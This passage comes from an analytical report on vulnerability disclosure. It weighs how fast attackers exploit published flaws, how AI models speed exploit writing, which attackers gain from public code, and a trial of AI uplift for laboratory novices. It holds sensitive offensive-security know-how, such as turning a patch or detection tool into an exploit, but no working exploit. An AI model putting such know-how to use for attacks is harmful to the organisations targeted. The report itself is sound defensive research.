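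Riley's other example shows the speed better. In late August, attackers were exploiting two unpatched flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Within a day of the flaws' disclosure, security researchers had used language models to produce working exploits. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably also relied on language models hit hundreds of organisations. In one, the attackers gained administrator control of the network within minutes. The researchers' result is stronger evidence of what a model can do in a day, because the attackers may have started from exploits already circulating.

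### When a rough idea is enough

An account from August 2026 suggests that AI agents can find a flaw with much less information than a patch provides. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who works on open-source software, as finding that agents could locate a flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about". Someone with the same rough idea could have been exploiting the flaw well before the public patch.

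A searcher who has a hint knows that a flaw exists and roughly where to look. Suppose a program has 2,000 files and an agent needs an hour to examine each one. A full search would take the agent 2,000 hours and may find nothing. Someone who hears that the flaw concerns picture captions might need to examine only ten files, and would have good reason to expect to find it.

This is one expert's account, and we can't tell from it how much the hint contributed. An agent with the same code and no hint might also have found the flaw, since Mythos Preview found thousands without being told where they were. Both possibilities are a problem for secrecy, because small leaks have become dangerous if the hint was decisive, and attackers with capable models don't have to wait for a leak if it wasn't.

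Open-source developers usually handle serious flaws under an embargo, meaning that the few people who know the details keep them secret until a fix is ready. This works best when outsiders can do little with a partial leak. The programmer Simon Willison concludes from Madhavapeddy's experience that existing embargo practices no longer suit how fast agents find flaws.

### Two figures about the first 48 hours

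When someone does publish code, attackers can move even faster. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) tracked attacks on flaws that had a public proof of concept, and 88% of the exploitation it observed from January to June 2026 took place within 48 hours of the code's release. The figure covers only attacks CrowdStrike observed, so it leaves out every flaw whose published code nobody used.

In November, *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported a newer CrowdStrike figure in different terms: attackers exploited 91% of vulnerabilities with public proof-of-concept code within 48 hours. The 91%, like the 88%, seems to be a share of observed exploitation, because the article later refers to attacks in under two days "in most observed cases". Taken literally, the figure would mean that almost every published proof of concept leads to an attack within two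 days.

The two readings give very different numbers. In the Cyentia Institute's data for 2017 to 2020, 65 of every 1,000 flaws had public exploit code, and attackers exploited 13 of those 65. If attackers exploited 88% of the 13 within 48 hours, that would be about 11 flaws, or one in six of the 65. If they had exploited 91% of all 65, the number would be 59.

More recent data also rule out the literal reading, unless most attacks go unrecorded. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy removed 2,046 flaws from their list of exploited flaws because the only evidence that these had been exploited was published exploit code. Their final list contains 1,367 flaws with both a recorded attack and a dated public exploit, so in this collection, flaws with public code and no recorded attack outnumber those with both.

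Exploitation is rarer still among all flaws. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had evidence of exploitation for 3,690 of about 418,000 CVEs, or 0.9%. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, about 0.2% of the more than 67,000 new CVEs that Greig cites by late September. The Cyentia Institute's figure of 3.7% is the highest. The figures vary with how long people had watched for attacks and what they accepted as evidence, and all of them miss attacks that nobody detected.

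Most flaws will never need an emergency response, even among those with public exploit code. But if attackers do use a published exploit, they will probably start within two days, so defenders have little time to wait and see which flaws will be attacked.

### What happens in the first hours

CrowdStrike reported early activity involving CVE-2026-31431, a Linux flaw that let someone with limited access to a computer take fuller control of it. The flaw became public on 29 April 2026, and a researcher released exploit code and technical details the same day. CrowdStrike detected widespread use of the exploit the next day. It found activity by a group linked to Belarus just over 20 hours after disclosure.

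About 94% of the events in the first 24 hours involved testing with methods based on the public code. Attackers test machines before an attack, but researchers and administrators also test them to check whether they are vulnerable. If the 88% includes such tests, part of the rush in the first 48 hours was not hostile. The code and the announcement also came out on the same day, so their effects can't be separated by date.

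Another case from CrowdStrike is React2Shell, a flaw in React, a widely used set of tools for building websites. In the four days after disclosure, the company's analysts followed up more than 800 leads at more than 80 victims. A lead is a suspicious sign that an analyst decides to check, not necessarily a separate attack, but the total gives some idea of how much work one disclosure can create for defenders.

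In the fastest case Lagonsin reports, the first exploitation came 35 minutes after the release of proof-of-concept code. This minimum is useful as a warning but is a poor guide to the usual delay. The more cases a company watches, the more likely it is to see an extremely fast one, even if attackers in general have not sped up.

CrowdStrike expects AI to shorten these times further, but says they were already shrinking before the most capable models appeared. The 88% figure therefore cannot be used to measure AI's effect.

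### Why the date of the first attack is often missing

All these figures depend on when an attack began, which is often unknown. Victims may not notice an intrusion until much later. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite work by Charrier and Weiner, who found that people rarely publish the date of first exploitation, or give only the month or quarter. A honeypot records only attacks on itself, from the day it starts monitoring for them. Most of the other dates come from catalogue listings, which can appear years late.

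Patch dates are scarce too. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a dated patch for only 590 of 3,758 exploited flaws, or 16%. Many records show that a patch exists but have no field for its date. The available dates are often for patches from companies that redistribute the software, which may come out months after the original developers' patches. None of the records gave the date when someone reported the flaw to its vendor.

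After setting aside days on which a catalogue had listed or imported many flaws at once, the researchers had 455 flaws to compare.

| Recorded order | Flaws | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Patch before exploitation | 307 | 188 days |
| Exploitation before patch | 59 | 7.6 days |
| Same day, order unknown | 89 | Not known |

Most of the gaps in the first row end on the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which may be later than the first attack, so they don't show that attackers usually wait six months after a patch. The 7.6-day figure has the same weakness, because for 50 of the 59 flaws the exploitation date was also a listing date.

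A small error in such records can greatly change how many flaws seem to have been attacked before disclosure. One catalogue had filled in 375 listing dates with the date the flaw's own record appeared. When these were treated as real listing dates, 157 flaws seemed to have been under attack before disclosure. Excluding those dates reduced the number to 69.

Estimates of seemingly similar delays also vary widely depending on which flaws and dates a study uses. Public exploit code appeared a median of 610 days after disclosure in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data, compared with two days in Householder and colleagues' data. But Bonhomme and Dulaunoy studied only flaws that attackers had exploited, and they could date an exploit only from the archives and channels they collected, so they missed any earlier publication elsewhere.

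### What a negative time to exploit means

The best-known series on speed comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. Its "time to exploit" is the number of days from the release of a patch to the first observed attack:

time to exploit = date of first observed exploitation − date of patch

*The find-fix asymmetry* (2026) collects the averages from Mandiant's reports.

| Year | Average time to exploit |
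|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

A negative time to exploit means attacks began before the patch came out. For example, if attackers first use a flaw on 1 June and the vendor releases a patch on 8 June, the time to exploit is −7 days. A negative average doesn't mean that attackers used every flaw before its patch came out, or that installing patches is useless.

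The average mixes zero-days with flaws that attackers exploited only after a patch. Suppose attackers exploit seven flaws 30 days before their patches and three flaws 50 days after. The average is (7 × −30 + 3 × 50) ÷ 10 = −6 days, even though users had 50 days to install the patches for the other three flaws.

If attackers got better at working from patches and exploited five more flaws, each two days after its patch, the average would rise from −6 to about −3 days. Defenders would seem to have gained time, even though they were worse off. This could happen, since Google's figures for 2026 show exploitation of patched flaws growing faster than exploitation of zero-days. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy avoid the problem by reporting the two groups separately.

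The fall below zero is therefore poor evidence that patches or published code turn into attacks faster. A zero-day attacker already had an exploit when the patch came out, so the details released with the patch could help only other attackers. To measure how quickly other attackers work, a researcher would have to exclude zero-days and track each remaining flaw from the day of its patch.

### What withholding exploit code still achieves

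If attackers can work out an exploit from a patch, withholding exploit code only delays them and raises their costs. In the example based on Arora and colleagues' model, an attacker who can spend up to $900 on an exploit gives up if writing one from the patch takes $5,000 worth of skilled work. If an AI agent can do that work in a day for $100, the attack still goes ahead, a day later and for slightly less profit.

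The value of a delay depends on how quickly people install the patch. Suppose 1,000 machines are vulnerable and users patch 2% of the remaining ones each day. A delay of one day protects 20 machines, while a delay of 30 days protects about 455. Anthropic generally holds back technical details for 30 days after a patch. This provides most of that protection only against attackers who cannot work out an exploit from the patch themselves. It delays attackers who can do what the PaperCut researchers did by about a day.

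*The find-fix asymmetry* puts the time organisations need to repair serious flaws at roughly 48 to 76 days, with little recent improvement. According to Faisal, Google's researchers think 24 hours is now a realistic limit for systems exposed to the internet. Faster patching would do more to close that gap than any decision about publishing exploit code.

Withholding code still has some effect, because attackers keep using what others publish. In one of the cases Lagonsin describes, someone released a tool to help defenders detect a flaw in cPanel, a program for managing websites. Attackers made a minor change to the tool's code to turn it into an exploit, which they used widely. They might have written their own exploit without the tool, but adapting it was easier. The case also shows that publishing a detection tool can give attackers much the same thing as publishing the exploit.

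Public exploit code may also direct attackers to a particular flaw. With more than 10,000 disclosures a month, even attackers with automated systems have to choose which patches to study, and a working exploit shows them that one is worth studying. Some patches will also be harder for an AI to use than others. The program that Google found compared the code of web applications, and its success there would not show that it could handle a device whose maker releases only machine code.

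Withholding details matters more before a patch exists, because attackers have no repair to study. But withholding only the code may not be enough at that stage. Madhavapeddy's experience suggests that the names of the product and the affected feature can be what helps an attacker. A name reveals more when there is less code left to search. OpenAI's disclosure that Astra had found two unknown flaws in V8 gave attackers little help, because V8 is a large program that many experts have already examined. The same statement about a plug-in with a few hundred lines of code would have come close to revealing where the flaws were.

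## Which attackers gain

The effect of a publication depends on who reads it. In this section, a skilled attacker is one who could build a working exploit from a patch or a written description, and an unskilled attacker is one who could not. A skilled group that can turn a patch into an exploit in a day loses little when researchers withhold exploit code, but an unskilled attacker may have to give up the attack. Many attackers fall somewhere in between, and some unskilled attackers can buy what they need.

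### What skilled groups take from public code

CrowdStrike saw a Belarus-linked group exploiting a Linux flaw within a day of its disclosure. Lagonsin reports that the group modified the public exploit and used it against a Ukrainian government body. CrowdStrike also found an Iran-linked group using a modified public exploit, which carried 13 payloads (code that runs once an exploit has opened a way in). The payloads looked for further targets, created user accounts and kept the intruders' access open.

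Both groups changed the code before using it, which suggests that they understood it and could have written their own. If so, publication mainly saved them time, though we don't know how much. The researchers who used language models on the PaperCut flaws needed only a day, so the groups may have saved as little as that. A group working by hand on a harder flaw might have saved weeks.

Some skilled attackers don't need published details. The flaw in cPanel, the website management program, became public at the end of April 2026. The head of the hosting company KnownHost has confirmed that the company saw attempts to exploit it as early as 23 February, about 64 days before any advisory or patch, according to webhosting.today's *the cpanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026).

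Other attackers arrived after disclosure and used public exploit code. On 2 May, researchers found a server that an unidentified attacker had left exposed while targeting government and military bodies in South-East Asia. In *Multiple threat actors actively exploit cPanel vulnerability (CVE-2026-41940)*, Help Net Security quotes the researchers as saying that the attacker "relied heavily" on public proof-of-concept code. The targets suggest espionage, but we can infer little about the attacker's skill from the use of public code, because even an expert has no reason to write an exploit that someone else has already published.

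Even capable groups will try public code that turns out to be useless. *2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, Baines and Black, 2026) describes Earth Lamia, a China-linked group that used exploits from the code-sharing site GitHub to try to attack the React2Shell flaw within hours of its disclosure. For the first couple of days after disclosure, all the React2Shell exploits on GitHub were fake, so the group probably had no immediate success.

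Skilled groups also get exploits from each other and from companies. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Look What You Made Us Patch* that Chinese espionage groups increasingly seem to share exploits with otherwise separate groups. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to surveillance vendors and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. A government that can buy a working exploit gains less from a published one.

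### Ransomware that needs no public code

Criminals such as ransomware groups, which lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, can keep exploits private too. Condon and colleagues work for VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation and sells exploits to defenders. They counted 39 flaws disclosed in 2025 that ransomware groups had used by the end of the year. In January 2026, a third of these still had no public or commercial exploit. This is a share of flaws, so it doesn't measure what share of groups or attacks relied on private code.

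Related flaws also distort a sample this small. Three of the flaws without public exploits were in one product, VMware's ESXi, and attackers used them together. Another was in GoAnywhere, a program for transferring files. People have published code to exploit that flaw, but it works only with a secret key that nobody outside the attackers is known to have.

About two-thirds of the flaws used for ransomware had public exploit code. Among all flaws with 2025 CVE numbers, only 26% had public exploit code or details by the end of the year. As with the Cyentia Institute's figures, the code may have attracted criminals, or criminals' attacks may have prompted researchers to write it.

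The order of events favours the second explanation for many of these flaws. Condon and colleagues say that 22 of the 39 flaws (56.4%) were discovered because financially motivated attackers were already exploiting them. Publication could not have caused those first attacks, though it may have helped groups that attacked later.

Google's count is much lower. Charrier and colleagues linked nine of the 90 zero-days they tracked in 2025 to groups seeking money, and two of those nine to attacks that ended in ransomware. VulnCheck draws on more than 500 sources, and the two teams probably set different standards for attributing attacks to a group. Neither figure is precise enough to show how often ransomware depends on private exploits, but both show that it sometimes does.

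Private exploits can also become public without help from researchers. In October 2025, the extortion group Cl0p was threatening companies whose data it had taken from Oracle's business software. A rival group accused Cl0p of using an exploit intended for the rival's own attacks, and posted the code on Telegram. Oracle disclosed a flaw in the software the next day, but researchers generally think the posted code exploited a second flaw, which Oracle disclosed later.

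### When copying is cheaper than writing

Allodi and colleagues distinguish specialised groups, which choose a few valuable targets, from mass attackers, who go after many less valuable ones. Mass attackers seldom build their own exploits and instead take them from a shared pool, often by buying them. These are the "work-averse" attackers who keep using an old exploit while it is still profitable.

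In the model, the number of machines an exploit can still reach falls as users install patches:

machines still vulnerable = N × θ × e^(−λt)

An attacker can keep using an exploit long after patching begins. In one study, patching 90% of vulnerable machines could take more than six months. At that speed, an exploit that works on 200,000 machines at first still works on 100,000 after about 54 days and on 20,000 after six months.

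For an attacker who already has a working exploit, a second one adds only the machines that the first cannot reach. Suppose an old exploit works on 20% of a million machines. If a newly disclosed flaw affects 25%, but 18% of all machines have both flaws, an exploit for the new one adds just 7%, or 70,000 machines. At 10 cents per machine, it brings in $7,000. An attacker who would have to spend $10,000 to write the new exploit would keep using only the old one, but would add the new one if someone published code that took $500 to adapt.

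The cost of writing an exploit holds this attacker back, so free code can help them more than it helps a spy agency. For *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017), Allodi spent six months gaining entry to a Russian criminal market, then collected prices for exploits traded between 2010 and 2017 and compared them with Symantec's records of attacks. Exploits cost between $150 and $8,000, and the more expensive ones were less likely to appear in large-scale attacks. This is a correlation, but it is what we would expect if cost limits use.

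Publishing technical details helps attackers less if they can pay for tools. Some sellers rented out exploit kits, which are web servers that automatically attack visitors' computers, by the week or month. Someone who can afford a kit can get a working attack without understanding it, so publication may save them a few hundred dollars without raising their chance of success.

RondoDox, a network of hijacked devices that grew quickly in late 2025, shows what happens when adding an exploit takes almost no work. Condon and colleagues saw it try 38 different flaws, disclosed between 2013 and 2025. Its operators seem to have chosen exploits mainly because they were available. This is consistent with the model of a work-averse attacker, which predicts a small collection when exploits take a lot of work to add, because copying code takes little.

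The RondoDox botnet often began using a flaw several months after its disclosure. Many of the routers, cameras and similar devices that such botnets attack are never patched. Because the attackers can wait, holding exploit code back for 30 days does little to protect those devices.

### Published code that does not work

An unskilled person gains an ability from published code only if the code works, or if someone or something can repair it. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* collected 470,921 reports from 13 platforms and asked eight security experts to reproduce 150 flaws from the published material. The experts could reproduce 42 of them (28%) by following the reports directly.

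Reports typically lacked about 30% of the details needed to reproduce a flaw, such as the software version or the steps that trigger it. Experts failed to reproduce nearly three in four flaws, so an unskilled reader would presumably fail more often.

However, the 28% could be too low or too high as an estimate of how much published code is ready for an attack, because reproducing a flaw and attacking someone are different tasks. It could be too low because one of the main obstacles in the study was setting up a computer with the right vulnerable software, which an attacker's victim has already done. But experts in the study only had to trigger the flaw, while an attacker usually needs the resulting failure to do something useful, so the figure could also be too high.

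Very little exploit code is a finished tool. VulnCheck added nearly 20,000 exploits to its collection in 2025, and more than 98% were proofs of concept. Only 417 were "weaponised", meaning an attacker could use them repeatedly and on different versions of the target. About 70% of those were private or commercial, which left roughly 125 that anyone could download. VulnCheck sells weaponised exploits, so it has a reason to stress how poor the free ones are, but the usability study supports the same conclusion.

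AI has added to the published code that looks like an exploit but does not work as one. Condon and colleagues describe a GitHub project, starred by 321 users, that was described as running an attacker's code on the Redis database program. The functions meant to do this only wrote messages to a log, next to comments about what "the real exploit" would do. Defenders at many organisations also spent time on the first published exploit for React2Shell, which did not use the flaw either.

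Other published code attacks the person who runs it. *Beyond the Surface* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2022) examined 47,285 GitHub projects presented as exploits for flaws from 2017 to 2021. It checked them for hidden instructions, infected programs and connections to known malicious addresses, and found such signs in 899 projects (1.9%). Some were written to steal data from the user's computer, and others to install malware on it.

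The true share may differ, because the researchers could recognise only certain signs and downloaded the projects in April 2022. In *Exploring the landscape of CVE-related Proof-of-Concepts published on GitHub*, Robin The (2026) counted more than 93,000 projects in 2024 that referred to only 6,531 flaws. Most of the projects were copies, so someone who finds ten exploits for a flaw may have found ten copies of the same exploit.

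Fake or malicious code hinders unskilled attackers more than experts, who can read the code and recognize the problem. Unskilled attackers have to rely on appearances, and El Yadmani and colleagues found that a project's popularity did not distinguish malicious code from the rest.

For a famous flaw, the protection that broken exploits give users soon disappears. VulnCheck counted 236 valid public exploits for React2Shell within four weeks of its disclosure, and an attacker needs only one. Fewer people write exploits for obscure flaws, so the only one ever published may be a broken proof of concept. The failure rate therefore protects users of little-known software best, at least until attackers can have the code repaired cheaply.

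### Faster and cheaper attacks with AI

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The NCSC said AI was making attacks faster, larger in scale, more persistent and cheaper (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining freely available hacking frameworks, originally built for security teams to test their own defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

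The attackers in this case used published tools, but the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new and that the tools provided "no new capability" to a typical attacker. A typical attacker already knows how to break into poorly protected systems, so AI saves them time and money, much as public code does. The NCSC's statement does not address how much the same tools help someone with no experience.

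The timing of the rise is also uncertain. Three weeks earlier, officials had said that software companies were finding far more flaws with AI but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Both statements can be true, because attackers may have used AI in more of their attacks without exploiting many more flaws. The NCSC gave no count of attacks by unskilled people, a figure that would show whether AI was bringing in newcomers.

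The strongest models can do more than the tools in those attacks. By the time the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on 1 December, two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute had not planted a flaw in the exercise for them to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. This is evidence of what models can do in a test, and unskilled criminals may not have access to models that strong.

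### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether AI gives beginners an ability they lack. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could search the internet, but only one could use AI models.

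Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers set five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus used in research. Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

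| Outcome | With AI and internet | With internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main outcome, the AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the internet group's, but one more success in the AI group would have almost closed the gap. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it to 2.6 times. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Because so few in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

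Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and its members who grew cells did so about six days earlier than those in the other group. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that combined all the tasks. They estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62.

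In their chats with participants, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. These errors, which a novice can't easily spot, help explain why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows hand movements better than text does. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

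The trial used models that are now old, mostly systems such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the end. The researchers had access to versions without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the filters do not explain the low success rate. But newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

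The trial also removed some obstacles that a real attacker would face. The participants had a laboratory, materials and pay, and did each task separately without having to combine them into one project. But they could not study outside the sessions or ask a person for help.

The beginners without AI could read anything on the open internet, but 71 of 76 failed to complete the core tasks. No group worked without the internet, so we can't calculate how much published material helped. It can't have added more than 6.6 percentage points, because that was the group's entire success rate.

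### From a vague description to a working attack

An AI model working on software can run its own attempt, read the error message and try again, so its user doesn't have to recognise a wrong answer, which many of the novices couldn't do. The work also requires no manual skill. In the clearest case of a model supplying the missing skill, Anthropic engineers without security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit and had one the next morning.

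Language models can also fill gaps in what other people publish. In the usability study, the researchers raised the share of 150 flaws they could reproduce from 28% to 78.7% by combining reports from several sources and having language models infer missing details and diagnose errors. But security experts did the work, and the study doesn't separate the effect of the models from that of the additional sources. An unskilled person with a weaker model might reproduce far fewer flaws.

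If an attacker can obtain and test the software, a strong model can probably turn a vague description into an attack that the attacker could not have written alone. The evidence for cheap models is weaker, because the NCSC's account describes criminals using them against familiar weaknesses, which is an easier task. The only large trial of laboratory work suggests that models from 2025 could not reliably do the same there, and it is weak evidence about models from late 2026.

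A vague description may add little even when a model can use it, because a strong enough model may find the flaw without it. The figures below are invented. Each row represents an unskilled person using a different model.

| Model | Success with the model alone | Success with the model and a vague description | Uplift from the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4 points |
| Intermediate | 1% | 20% | 19 points |
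| Strong | 60% | 70% | 10 points |

A published description helps an attacker most when their model can use the technique described but would rarely find it unaided. As attackers move to stronger models, the same description can add more danger at first and less later, although the total danger keeps rising. A publisher trying to estimate how much danger a description will add therefore needs to know which models attackers can get and roughly when they will get better ones.

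### Example: 50 skilled attackers and 5,000 unskilled ones

The number of attackers at each skill level matters as much as the uplift. In this invented example, a publication reaches 50 skilled attackers and 5,000 unskilled ones, and each makes one attempt.

| | Skilled | Unskilled |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 50 | 5,000 |
| Successes without the publication | 90%, or 45 | 0.1%, or 5 |
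| Successes with the publication | 95%, or 47.5 | 2%, or 100 |
| Additional successes | 2.5 | 95 |
| Additional damage if every success does 1 unit | 2.5 | 95 |
| Additional damage if a skilled success does 100 units | 250 | 95 |

If every successful attack does the same damage, almost all the harm from publishing comes from the unskilled group, even though 98% of its members still fail. If a skilled attacker's success does 100 times as much damage as an unskilled attacker's, most of the harm comes from the skilled group. The two groups contribute equally when it does 38 times as much damage (95 ÷ 2.5).

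The estimated effect of publication on total damage also depends on how much damage each successful attack is assumed to do. If they all do equal damage, publication nearly triples the total, from 50 units to 147.5. If each success by a skilled attacker does 100 units of damage, publication raises the total by about 8%, from 4,505 to 4,850, so most of the harm would have happened anyway.

Unreliable code lowers the unskilled group's share of the gain. Experts could directly reproduce 28% of the flaws. If the published material works for the same share of unskilled attackers, and the 2% success rate applies only to those attackers, the unskilled group gains about 27 successes instead of 95. The skilled group then matters more once each of its successes does about 11 times as much damage as an unskilled one. If AI help makes the material work for 78.7% of unskilled attackers, they gain about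 75 successes, and the skilled group matters more only once its successes do 30 times as much damage.

The example leaves out time, which seems to be the main thing skilled attackers gain. If the publication lets them make four attempts in the time three used to take, the 50 skilled attackers make about 67 attempts. At a 95% success rate, about 63 of those succeed. That is about 18 more successes than before publication, compared with a gain of 2.5 when each attacker makes only one attempt. A success by a skilled attacker then has to do only about five times as much damage as one by a less skilled attacker for the skilled group to account for more of the harm.

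## What defenders gain from published detail

Defenders read the same publications as attackers and use them for five main purposes. Each purpose requires a different amount of detail, as the caption flaw in the photo viewer illustrates.

| Purpose | Enough detail for the photo viewer | What further detail adds |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what to patch first | The affected versions, the severity, and whether attackers are using the flaw | Proof that the flaw is as easy to exploit as the severity suggests |
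| Test their own systems | The affected versions, if they know what they have installed | A test picture that shows whether a machine really crashes |
| Write a detection rule | The cause: a caption length that does not match the file | A sample picture to try the rule on |
| Press a slow vendor | The fact that the flaw exists and the vendor knows about it | Proof, if the vendor denies that the flaw is real |
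| Check a claim | The cause and the steps that trigger the crash | The picture itself |

The first three levels of detail cover most of the middle column, and the fourth, directly usable material, covers most of the last. The case for publishing exploit code therefore depends on how much the entries in the last column help defenders.

### Deciding what to patch first

Few organisations can install every patch at once, so they look for signs that attackers will use a flaw. Public exploit code is a good one. In the Cyentia Institute's data, attackers exploited 20% of the flaws with public code and 2.6% of those without it. An organisation that patched the flaws with public code first would cover 35% of the exploited flaws with 6.5% of the work.

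Published code may attract some of the attacks that it helps defenders anticipate. Without it, defenders would lose a warning but might also avoid some of them.

Defenders would still have other warnings if exploit code were not published. CISA's catalogue lists flaws that attackers are already using. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, publishes a daily estimate of the chance that attackers will exploit each CVE in the next 30 days. According to Mosk, the estimate combines observed attacks with features of the flaw, including whether exploit code exists. A researcher with a working exploit can also announce that it works without releasing the code.

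How users receive patches may matter more than any warning, because automatic updates don't require anyone to read a technical description first. In the Cyentia Institute's data, organisations fixed half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft software in about 22 days, but took roughly 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP.

### Exploit code released before the patch

People who favour releasing exploit code early argue that it makes the danger tangible, pushes organisations to patch and helps security companies detect attacks. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute tested this by comparing flaws whose first public exploit came out before the patch with those whose first came out after. The table combines the Cyentia Institute's averages with figures from SC Magazine's *Publishing exploits early doesn’t encourage patching or help defense, data shows*.

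| | Code before the patch | Code after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to fix | 63 days | 53 days |
| Systems patched after 3 months | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Systems patched after 6 months | 57.5% | 59.3% |
| Systems patched after 12 months | 67.8% | 70.6% |
| Median time from patch to detection signature | 27 days | 4 days |

Early code did not speed up patching, but there is little evidence that it slowed patching, because the shares of patched systems differ by only two or three percentage points. The mean patching times apparently leave out systems that nobody patched. If 30% of systems still lacked the patch after a year, the mean over all systems would have to exceed 100 days.

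A slightly different mix of vendors could also produce the ten-day gap. Suppose organisations take 20 days to fix vendor A's flaws and 220 days to fix vendor B's, whether or not exploit code exists. If vendor B accounts for 16.5% of the flaws in one group and 21.5% in the other, the average fix times are 53 and 63 days.

The difference in detection is much larger, which is surprising because security companies could have studied the early code even before the patch came out. This may be because early code is a sign of failed coordination. When a finder and a vendor work together, they can prepare an advisory on what security companies should look for. When someone posts code without warning, the companies may have to work that out for themselves. The extra 23 days would then reflect the lack of preparation rather than the code itself.

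All the flaws in this comparison had public exploit code at some point. The results are therefore evidence against releasing code before a patch, but we can't tell from them whether releasing it afterwards helps defenders more than never releasing it.

### Testing a system, and the cPanel tool

Defenders cannot always tell from a version number whether a machine is vulnerable. An administrator may have switched off the affected feature, or a company that redistributes the software may have fixed the flaw without changing the version number. A test that tries to trigger the flaw is more direct.

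Defenders seem to use public exploit code to test whether their systems are vulnerable. Most of the early activity CrowdStrike saw around one Linux flaw was testing, though some of the testers were probably attackers. Exploit code that doesn't work can mislead defenders, because it fails on vulnerable machines too. An administrator who ran one of the fake React2Shell exploits might have concluded that a vulnerable website was safe.

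A working test may be close to an exploit. To find out whether an attacker could get into a system, a testing tool may have to take the same first steps as the attacker and then stop. An attacker who gets the tool only has to change what happens next. For the cPanel detection tool that Lagonsin describes, that took only a minor edit. Some attackers had been exploiting the flaw that the tool detects before its disclosure, so the tool made attacks easier but was not the only way to carry them out.

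Attackers can still make use of a harmless demonstration. One exploit writer interviewed in *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, by Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues, built a demonstration that made a database pause. The pause proved, without damaging anything, that an outsider could run commands. But an attacker who obtained the code could replace the pause with a different command. A tool that only checks whether the patch is present reveals much less, though its results are sometimes wrong.

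### Does disclosure make vendors faster?

A vendor may delay fixing a flaw that nobody else knows about. Publishing the flaw puts the vendor's customers and reputation at risk, which gives it a reason to hurry. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment.

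If a vendor has a 1% chance each day of finishing a patch, the average wait is 100 days. If disclosure raises the daily chance to 2.5%, the average wait falls to 40 days. Users then get the patch 60 days sooner on average, but the flaw is public while they wait.

A simpler analysis, Shape of Code (2016), plotted how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 stayed unpatched, and the raw curves did not support the popular belief that public pressure makes vendors patch faster. But the publicly disclosed flaws may have differed from the privately reported ones. For example, if people tended to report the most serious flaws privately and vendors fixed serious flaws first, private reports would appear to work faster even if publicity helped. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues tried to adjust for such differences, so their estimate is the better evidence, but it is reliable only if they measured the relevant ones.

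The data are also more than 20 years old. Vendors now expect deadlines, though many still miss them. Before firms received Mythos Preview, those in Mosk's study fixed within 90 days only 28% of the flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, a large reporting programme, had sent them.

This evidence is about disclosing that a flaw exists, which does not require publishing exploit code. Someone who finds a flaw can pressure the vendor by naming the product and describing the risk, and may need to publish more only if the vendor denies the flaw exists.

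### Why exploit writers publish, and what they hold back

In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Al Alsadi and colleagues interviewed 16 people who write proofs of concept, including professional security testers, consultants and independent researchers from five continents. The team recruited participants largely through professional networks, and people with something to hide had good reason to decline, so the sample probably leans towards the more responsible writers.

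Several participants said they wrote code to get flaws fixed or to let others reproduce the problem. Others mentioned money, careers, or pride in their skill, and one said writing a weaponised exploit was "the most fun". Exploit writers therefore don't necessarily produce the code defenders need most, and some would go further than a demonstration requires because they enjoy the challenge.

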